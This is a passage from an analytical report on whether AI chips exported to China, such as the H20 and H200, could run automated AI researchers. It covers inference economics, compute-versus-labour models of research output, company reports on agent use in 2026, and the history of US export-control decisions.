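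| H200 or H20, writing long texts | 7,000 or 5,600 tokens per second per server | 1.25-fold |

The two ends of the first range measure different things. The 240,000-token figure represents a person's thinking speed, but a model may need more or fewer tokens to reach the same result. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need by this measure. On the METR tasks, however, GPT-5 needed more tokens than a person would.

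The METR figures are the better basis because they come from actual work. However, they cover only software tasks, and Epoch AI multiplies the one-hour figures by eight to estimate a workday. That is safe if the workday consists of eight separate one-hour jobs. A single eight-hour job may take more than eight times the tokens, since the agent has to keep track of what it has already done and may have to abandon an approach after hours of work.

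Converting an agent's tokens into workdays requires knowing how long a person would take to get as far as the agent did, and there is little data on this for AI research in particular. METR (2026) observes that only a few good benchmarks test whether agents can improve training algorithms, and that most of these either have no human result to compare with or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

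There may be no single right number of automated researchers for a given stock of chips. If an operator uses spare capacity to make copies reason for longer or check one another, as Somala suggests, each worker uses more tokens per workday, so the chips can run fewer workers, but each may be better.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

By the middle of August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, whatever the agent achieves. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time. "Researchers" here means everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

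OpenAI also valued the tokens at list prices, the rates it charges outside developers. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the October median at $2,400 and the average running time at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

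These figures allow a rough check on the tokens in a workday. In August the top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, so the average was at least $940. Dividing that by 3.1 agent-workdays gives at least $300 per agent-workday. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10 at list prices, or $8 to $80 for a full day. OpenAI's agents therefore cost more than three times the top of that range for every eight hours they run.

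Some of the gap may come from what each figure covers. Epoch AI priced only the tokens a model writes, while an agent's bill normally also includes the files and test results it reads, and OpenAI's researchers may use more expensive models than GPT-5. An agent might also do more than one person's work in eight hours. If it does not, research agents use more computing power per workday than Epoch AI assumed, and the low end of the range of workers per chip is more realistic.

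Evidence on how much an agent-workday is worth is mixed. The Rundown AI describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents add the equivalent of four people, or two thirds of a person for each of the six. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, an agent-workday is worth about an eighth of a human one. The respondents were guessing about a trade they had never had to make, and their answers apply to teams that still have plenty of humans to direct the agents.

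Epoch AI found larger effects in some of the work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to write the code that 41 core contributors added. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's code for a single day was estimated at more than 24 hours of work 8 percent of the time, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler.

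OpenAI's use of agents has grown far faster than its stock of chips. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures recent growth by value, and the monthly doubling is consistent with the rise from $600 to $2,400 in two months. The company's computing power only quadrupled in 2025, so growth in the chip stock cannot explain most of the increase in use. Agents also became useful for more tasks, and OpenAI let researchers use a larger share of its chips.

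That share may still be small. If a research organisation had 2,000 people who each used $2,400 of tokens a day, it would use about $1.75 billion of tokens a year at list prices, or 3.5 percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Dean's forecast for that year was 4 percent. Such a company could run many more agents by taking chips from other work, so its stock of chips does not yet limit it. But if use kept doubling every month, its cost would exceed the $50 billion budget within five months. Somala's second premise, that the stock of chips limits the number of automated researchers, was probably not true of OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 but could become true quite soon.

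### Why the list price is not the cost of the chips

These dollar figures are based on OpenAI's list prices, so they don't convert directly into a number of chips. OpenAI pays for chips, buildings and electricity, mostly by renting from cloud companies. Its prices also have to help cover staff, the training of new models and the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on compute for inference, or about 67 cents per dollar of revenue. The $4 billion includes compute for free users, so serving paying customers cost less than that. Revenue also includes subscriptions, so the ratio is only a loose guide to the margin on tokens sold at list price.

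The price of running agents may be a poor guide to how many chips they need. Epoch AI says that the $50 billion for 2026 is about triple OpenAI's compute budget for 2025. Spread over an average stock of around a million H100-equivalents, the 2025 budget is roughly $45 per H100-equivalent per day. At that rate, the median researcher's $2,400 would rent about 50 of them for a day. Yet 5.7 agent-workdays is only about two agents running around the clock, and in the idealised calculation a single H200 has room for 25 copies.

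The real number of chips per researcher is presumably between a fraction of one and 50. OpenAI's models may be much larger than the one in the calculation, and its agents may read far more than they write and run in small batches for speed. Each of these would take more chip time. Profit margin would account for the rest of the gap.

An outside customer can fairly compare the list price of tokens with the cost of labour. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 for eight hours. An outside company that gave each engineer as many tokens as OpenAI's median researcher uses would pay three to six times as much for the tokens as for the engineer. OpenAI itself pays less for the tokens and probably more for the researcher.

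These prices matter little to a developer that can buy only as many chips as a government licenses. Its limit is chip time, so it can run more agents only by getting more output from each chip.

### More workers from the same chips

Output per chip has been rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Some of a fall like this comes from newer chips, and some may come from lower profit margins. Much of the rest comes from better software and from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and these improvements work on chips a company already owns.

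In the formula, the number of workers rises when a smaller model or better software increases the tokens a chip generates per day, or when a model that needs fewer attempts reduces the tokens per workday. At eight workers per chip, 100,000 H200s support 800,000 workers. If efficiency gains then cut the chip time for the same work to a tenth, the same chips would support 8 million. An estimate of a chip shipment's value to a research programme can therefore be out of date long before the chips wear out.

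Developers can use the gain to run a better model at the same cost instead of running more copies. Leading companies have good reason to do this when a better researcher is worth more than another mediocre one. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's bandwidth for automated research grows 2.5 times during 2027. The number of copies only doubles, but each copy becomes much more capable and nearly twice as fast.

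Efficiency gains change the balance between two countries only if one benefits more than the other, which can depend on the type of chip. On the H200, compressing the cache raises the number of workers per chip from 3–28 to about 14–142. On the H20, whose processor is too slow for the extra arithmetic, the same change leaves the range at about 2–21.

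## Whether more copies mean faster research

Somala's third premise is that more automated researchers speed up AI progress. The main objection is that research also needs experiments. A laboratory that runs ten times as many agents may get ten times as many proposals, but it cannot test ten times as many with the same experiment compute.

Somala acknowledges the need for experiments, so the dispute is about how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Extra researchers could design tests more carefully or discard weak ideas before using chip time on them. Sceptics reply that the remaining ideas still need large, compute-intensive tests.

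### Researchers and experiments

Economists often describe trade-offs like this with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) / σ

Here F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (from people or agents), and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can largely make up for missing compute with more labour. When it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^a × L^(1 − a). At any elasticity, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies output by ten.

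Suppose that the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The table shows how much output rises in this and other cases:

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

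With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however many agents the laboratory runs. With an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling, but the first tenfold increase in labour still raises it much less than tenfold.

The result also depends on the weight given to labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. Ten times the labour would then give five times the output. But that weight is for technology in general, and AI companies spend an unusually large share of their money on chips. If labour had a weight of 0.3, ten times the labour would only double output.

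### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for staff will buy a lot more compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute raises compute per employee by 2 percent.

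Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. A result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one, so useful experiments have to grow as the leading models grow. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

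The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of an experiment as large as the leading training run. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the leading run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much as before. Over the period that Whitfill and Wu studied, the companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. This looks like replacing people with chips if compute was getting cheaper, but if the cost of experiments was rising faster than wages, it looks like paying more for something the companies could not do without.

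The second version is more realistic about what researchers need, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes in effect that the number of large experiments never changed, so the data can hardly show how companies substitute between experiments and staff. The baseline version assumes that raw compute is the right measure. If that were true, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero.

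Both versions also assume that AI did no research work before 2025. They show how companies mixed people and chips as both grew, but no company in the data had ten times the staff on the same compute, so using either number to predict the effect of a sudden increase in agents would be risky.

Whitfill and Wu's model also suggests that laboratories could ease the bottleneck by extrapolating from small experiments. If a laboratory can reliably predict the result of a large experiment from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute the large one would need. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed. If agents kept getting better at it, experiments would hold back progress less, even in the more pessimistic version of the model.

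### Whether the gains compound

Somala also claims that the gains compound, because early breakthroughs lead to better automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu examine a simpler form of this, in which better algorithms let a company run more copies on the same chips. The speed at which algorithms improve is

θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research output as before, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the one before. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. With λ at 0.7, for example, the 3.2-fold increase in the table would speed up progress only 2.2-fold. Copies of a single model might duplicate one another's work more than people do, since they all have the same training.

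With the stock of chips fixed, progress runs away under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a) × λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

This example uses purely illustrative values of 0.5 for φ and 0.7 for λ. If the elasticity is above 1, their sum is 1.2, which exceeds the threshold of 1 for runaway progress. If the elasticity is 1 and the weights are equal, λ counts for half as much and the total is 0.85, which is too low. If the elasticity is below 1, runaway progress requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce runaway progress without AI.

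A small lead in inference chips could grow into a decisive one only if labour substitutes for experiments well enough and good ideas do not become scarce too quickly. Anthropic expects a great deal from automated research, but its *When AI builds itself* still qualifies the trend towards AI that develops its own successor with "given enough compute".

### Which chips can run the experiments

An experiment on a training method is a training run, usually a small one, so it depends heavily on arithmetic speed. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but it generated 80 percent as many tokens in the earlier calculation for long texts. The H20 can therefore run AI researchers but is poor at running the experiments they propose, while the H200 can do both.

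Suppose one laboratory has only H200s and another has the same number of H20s. Each divides its chips between agents and experiments in whatever way produces the most research, with equal weights and no human staff. Under the production function, the H20 laboratory would produce 29 percent as much research as the H200 laboratory at an elasticity of 0.5, 35 percent at 1 and 48 percent at 2. If its agents read ten tokens for every one they write, the 35 percent figure drops to about 20 percent.

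The H20 is worth much more to a laboratory that already has good training chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 H200s, with half running agents and half running experiments. If it buys 62,500 H20s and uses them all for agents that mostly write, they do the work of 50,000 H200s. The laboratory can then move 25,000 H200s from agents to experiments. This increases both agents and experiment compute by 50 percent, as buying 50,000 more H200s would have, and so produces 50 percent more research at any elasticity.

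Agents and experiments also overlap more than this suggests, because experiments involve inference too. Much of the training of recent models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which an H20 could do, and so is testing a finished model. For research that is mostly inference of this kind, the H20 would be less of a handicap than the comparison implies.

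In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean expected the leading company at the end of 2027 to use 6 percent of its compute to run automated researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent to produce training data. Experiments would therefore use almost six times as much compute as the agents. At an elasticity of 1, a company gets the most research by dividing its chips in proportion to the two weights, so Dean's split corresponds to a weight of about 0.15 for the agents. Ten times as many copies would then raise research output 1.4-fold. Dean did not derive the split from such a formula, but it suggests that equal weights may overstate the benefit of inference chips.

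### What AI companies reported in 2026

By autumn 2026, agents were doing a good deal of research work. OpenAI estimated that in October, agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

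Success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. That code helps determine how many tokens a chip can generate, so agents that wrote it well could allow more agents to run on the same chips. The low success rate limits one of the ways the gains might compound.

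OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. This is consistent with agents speeding up research, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, and more chips would raise the number of experiments with or without agents. The company named compute as one of the bottlenecks to progress and said it may become more important as others shrink.

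That same month, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and in the following week the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. This suggests that researchers already had more ideas than chips, because more of the freed chips would have stood idle if researchers had run short of ideas worth testing.

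OpenAI's staff survey gives a rough idea of the weights for compute and labour. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of headcount to keep the agents, and EconoTimes reports 30 percent of the team's compute as the alternative. If the two losses would hurt a team equally, an elasticity of 1 implies a weight of about 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labour. The agents would then be raising research output by about 23 percent, and ten times the labour would raise it 2.6-fold. The respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but they use both agents and experiments every day.

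Evidence about the overall speed of research is less consistent. The Rundown AI reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

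Google, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, according to its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The report adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

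The two statements are compatible because agents can save a lot of time on debugging and tuning without greatly shortening the path from an idea to a better model, if the remaining steps wait for experiments or people. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but they differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth, so the number of releases is a poor measure of the pace of research.

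None of these companies varied the number of copies while holding everything else constant. Their models improved during the year, and at OpenAI, at least, compute also grew. The evidence supports the view that AI assistance speeds up some research, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that more copies mean faster research.

### More copies or better ones

The production function above treats all labour as the same, which hides the choice between running more copies and running a better model.

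The speedup from agents depends on how much of the research work they can do. Suppose that every project needs a fixed mix of tasks and that agents do some of them instantly and for free, so people spend all their time on the rest. If agents can do half of the work, people finish twice as many projects, and if agents can do 90 percent, people finish ten times as many. Once there are enough copies for the tasks they can do, more copies add nothing, but a better model that raises the share from 50 to 90 percent increases output fivefold.

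At Anthropic, the model Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means it completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. By the same arithmetic, if that 26 percent took no time at all, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller because people have to check its work.

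*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of growth. Efficiency gains increase the AI labour each chip provides, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so extra labour on the automated tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage on the others. It leaves out experiment compute, so it would overestimate growth wherever experiments are scarce.

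In July 2026, METR published direct evidence on diminishing returns from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It then had AI agents work on the same problem, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March, and looked for the break-even budget, at which people would have achieved just as much for the same money. After more than $10,000 of spending, the break-even budgets ranged from nothing to about $3,000.

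The agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that survived a retest. Those based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but a break-even budget of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.2 percent, and beyond that people were more cost-effective. METR suggests that agents may be good at finding certain kinds of improvement and run out of them quickly. If so, a second copy of the same agent would mostly repeat the first one's findings, whereas a better model could find something new. Stronger models have come out since, so the break-even budget has probably risen.

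In most of METR's runs, experiments cost more than the agents' own tokens, making up 70 to 90 percent of the total. This is close to the 85 percent implied by Dean's split. The agents had constant access to four H100 servers, which METR thinks they used wastefully.

METR's 2024 *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found the same tendency in weaker models. It compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had eight.

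The opposite view is that enough copies can make up for a lack of individual brilliance. A team at Google DeepMind led by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argued in June 2026 that superintelligence would emerge even if models never got beyond human level, as long as computing power kept growing. *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a projection in which 1,000 copies multiply tenfold each year and reach 100 million after five years. This argument assumes a model that can already do everything a person can, which the agents of 2026 cannot. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and that more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

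Research judgement may not remain a human speciality for long, however. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' judgement and said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people. But they also said Codex had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### When human talent still matters

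Whitfill and Wu count research labour as people plus copies, on the assumption that a copy can fully replace a person. A weight for quality makes the formula more general:

L = H + q × N

Here H is the number of human researchers, N the number of copies, and q the share of one person's work that a copy can do. Consider again the hypothetical country with 2,000 researchers and 10,000 copies, and its rival with 1,000 researchers and 50,000 copies:

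| Value of a copy (q) | 2,000 people and 10,000 copies | 1,000 people and 50,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,100 | 1,500 |
| 0.025 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 0.125 | 3,250 | 7,250 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 51,000 |

The country with more people stays ahead only if a copy is worth less than a fortieth of a person. OpenAI's survey implied that an agent-workday is worth about an eighth of a human workday, which would put the country with more chips well ahead.

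But the formula assumes that copies can work without people, and that survey covered teams with plenty of people to direct the agents. Suppose each person can direct at most ten copies. The first country can still use all 10,000 of its copies, but the second can use only 10,000 of its 50,000. If a copy is worth an eighth of a person, the totals are 3,250 for the first country and 2,250 for the second, so the country with the larger human workforce is ahead. The second country would pull ahead only if each person could direct more than 18 copies.

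Most of OpenAI's researchers were probably below that level in October 2026. More than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI, and the average running time was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. It is unclear whether they could have directed many more, since the cost of tokens may also have limited how many they ran.

China's large supply of AI researchers still matters as long as agents need people to choose problems and check results. The number of researchers also affects how much China gains from each shipment of chips. If 10,000 extra copies do the work of 1,250 people, they add 63 percent to a workforce of 2,000 but 125 percent to one of 1,000. A country with fewer researchers can gain proportionally more, provided it has enough people to direct the copies.

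A shortage of compute for experiments would make additional researchers, human or AI, less valuable. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is low, a country with many researchers and few good training chips gains little from using H20s to run more AI researchers, and much more from using H200s to test the ideas it already has. The shortage would also make it more important to choose the right experiments, so China's best researchers could become more valuable even while an additional average researcher added very little.

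## How the United States barred and then allowed the H20 and the H200

The US government first barred and then allowed sales of both chips. Critics of the sales often talked about inference, and Somala's post also discussed automated research. The officials who made the decisions talked about supercomputers, trade negotiations, revenue and competition from Huawei. Since the reversals, the Chinese government has often done more than the US government to limit how many of the chips reach Chinese companies.

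### The H20 and the ban of April 2025

In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened its controls on AI chips, mainly to deny advanced computing to China's military. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies against redesigning chips to get around the limits. If a redesigned chip still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia nevertheless sold the H20 in China throughout 2024.

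Pressure to stop the sales grew in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Later that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay about DeepSeek that the government should ban the H20. He noted that the chip was less efficient than others for training but more efficient for sampling, or inference. Somala's longer argument about automated researchers followed in March.

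On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The restriction was a surprise because NPR had just reported that the White House had dropped its plans to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club.

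Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This differs from Somala's concern, because a supercomputer links thousands of chips to work on one problem, whereas copies of a model can run on small, separate groups of chips. The reference to memory bandwidth suggests that officials knew what was unusual about the H20. But supercomputers need memory bandwidth too, so this is weak evidence that they made the decision because of inference. The government also did not mention automated research in its explanation.

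Nvidia had large stocks of H20s that it could not easily sell elsewhere. It first warned of a write-down of up to $5.5 billion, but recorded a smaller one of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

### The July reversal and the 15 percent deal

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television the next day that the decision was part of a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He said it would also keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". A developer who writes software for Nvidia's chips has a reason to keep buying them instead of switching to Huawei's.

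Lutnick added that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. That is a fair description of its processing speed, but it leaves out how quickly language models can generate long texts on the chip, which was what worried its critics. They do this slightly faster on the H20 than on the H100.

Critics answered this point in letters to Lutnick. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the H20 was a powerful inference chip and well ahead of what China could make for itself. On 28 July, a group of 20 former officials and policy experts, among them Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a similar argument. They said that the H20 beat the H100 at inference, and that inference was behind the recent gains of reasoning models. They also warned about autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster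 battlefield decisions. Their main concern was what China's military could do with finished models, and their argument about inference didn't depend on AI systems doing research.

The New York Times (2025) reported on 10 August that the government would take a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's AI chip sales to China. Trump confirmed the next day that the cut was 15 percent of revenue and said the government had first asked for 20 percent. He also called the H20 "obsolete".

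At the end of August, some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call that month. Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, according to the call transcript published by AlphaStreet. The 15 percent deal was still only an understanding. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the call that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement", as Fortune (2025) reported.

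There were good reasons to doubt that such a regulation would be legal. The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for services, but it held in a 1998 case about a harbour tax that the charge must fairly match the service. A 15 percent share of billions of dollars in sales is unrelated to the cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of the chip rules, also prohibits fees for licence applications.

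The government could argue in its defence that Nvidia had agreed to pay and that a voluntary payment is not a tax. It could also point out that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China has never left an American state. Nvidia warned its investors that the arrangement might lead to lawsuits, but it had little reason to sue, since it might have lost the licences if it won.

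### Beijing discourages purchases

Lutnick's plan could work only if Chinese companies wanted the chips and were free to buy them. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden means of tracking the chip or shutting it down. Members of Congress had given the regulator a reason for suspicion by proposing that exported AI chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

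In August, Chinese officials began advising companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's comment about addiction had offended Chinese leaders and confirmed what they already thought about the risks of dependence. Nvidia soon asked suppliers to pause work on the chip. In September the regulator went further and told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

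Nvidia had said in August that it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems were resolved. It sold about $50 million. If the US government had collected its 15 percent of those sales, it would have received around $7.5 million.

The July reversal therefore had a much smaller effect on the supply of H20s than the April ban. Most of the H20s in China had arrived before April 2025.

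### The B30A and the H200

Nvidia next proposed the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China with half the processing power of the B300. Trump had said in August 2025 that a weakened Blackwell might be acceptable, and in late October he told reporters that the subject would come up at a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. After the meeting, Trump said it had not. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had opposed the sale. In early November, Trump said in a television interview that the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself, and the White House told federal agencies that it would not allow the B30A.

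In a post on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the government would receive 25 percent. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. He complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to design weakened products that nobody wanted, and he said that Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal. The post did not mention inference or AI research. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled H100s and H200s to China.

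Officials appear to have drawn the line by chip generation rather than by inference performance. If the B30A had exactly half of the B300's memory and bandwidth, eight of them would generate about 5,800 tokens per second in the earlier calculation for long texts, compared with 7,000 for eight H200s. The B30A would be the better training chip, with about a quarter more processing speed and support for 4-bit numbers. So the government refused the better chip for training and allowed the H200, which was probably better at running agents on long texts. This would have been an odd choice if the government had mainly been trying to limit the number of automated researchers in China.

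Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that Trump saw less of a security risk in selling the H200 to China because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the discussions. That comparison was between whole systems, and Huawei makes up for its weaker individual chips by linking hundreds of them together. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything in order to overwhelm Huawei, and allowing the H200 fell between the two.

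This argument covers inference only by implication. If Chinese companies could already buy equivalent systems, the H200 would add little to anything they used those systems for, including running research agents. But the argument depends on whether Huawei can make enough systems as well as on how they perform.

Opponents of the sale again talked mostly about general security concerns. Democratic senators said the sale would help China's military, its cyberattacks on American companies and its industry. IFP's report on Hopper chips was more technical and covered inference as well as training. As with the H20, the idea that the chips would run automated AI researchers came up in the debate but was not the main objection.

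### The January 2026 rule and the 25 percent charge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it released on 13 January and published two days later. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China with a presumption of denial, so exporters could apply but should expect a refusal. Under the new policy, it would consider each application on its merits if the chip fell within set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth.

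The rule came with conditions. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) lists the main ones:

- An independent laboratory has to test the chips before they go to China.
- Sales to China cannot exceed half the volume sold to American customers.
- Nvidia has to certify that it has enough supply for the American market.
- Chinese buyers have to declare that they will not use the chips for military purposes.

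None of these would stop a civilian buyer from running research agents. Only the volume limit would restrict the number of agents, and it is generous. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s, which would allow about one million for China if most of them went to American customers.

The government also changed the legal form of its share, from a cut of Nvidia's revenue to a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The chips stopped in the country because of the testing requirement. Congress has given the president broad powers to tax imports on national security grounds, so the government no longer needed to defend an export fee that export law seemed to prohibit.

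One could still argue that the tariff is an export tax under another name. It targeted chips that were about to be re-exported, and chips that pass through an American state are more clearly "exported from" one than chips shipped straight from Taiwan. American customs normally refunds most of the duty on re-exported goods, so the tariff raises money only if the government refuses the refund. As with the H20, the company best placed to challenge the tariff in court also wanted the licences.

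### Licences without deliveries

Nvidia hoped to begin deliveries before the Lunar New Year in mid-February. At a trade show in January, Huang told reporters that Beijing's approval would show up as "purchase orders" rather than an announcement, according to Quartz.

The H200 orders did not come, because Chinese officials told technology companies to pause them, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The article also describes how the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a security review of supply chains to reduce the country's dependence on American chips. Customs authorities told import agents not to let the H200 into the country. AI Directory, summarising a New York Times report from May, adds that officials told companies to avoid the chip except in narrow cases, partly because the United States could cut off the supply later. That fear was reasonable,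 because the United States had already barred the H20 before allowing it again.

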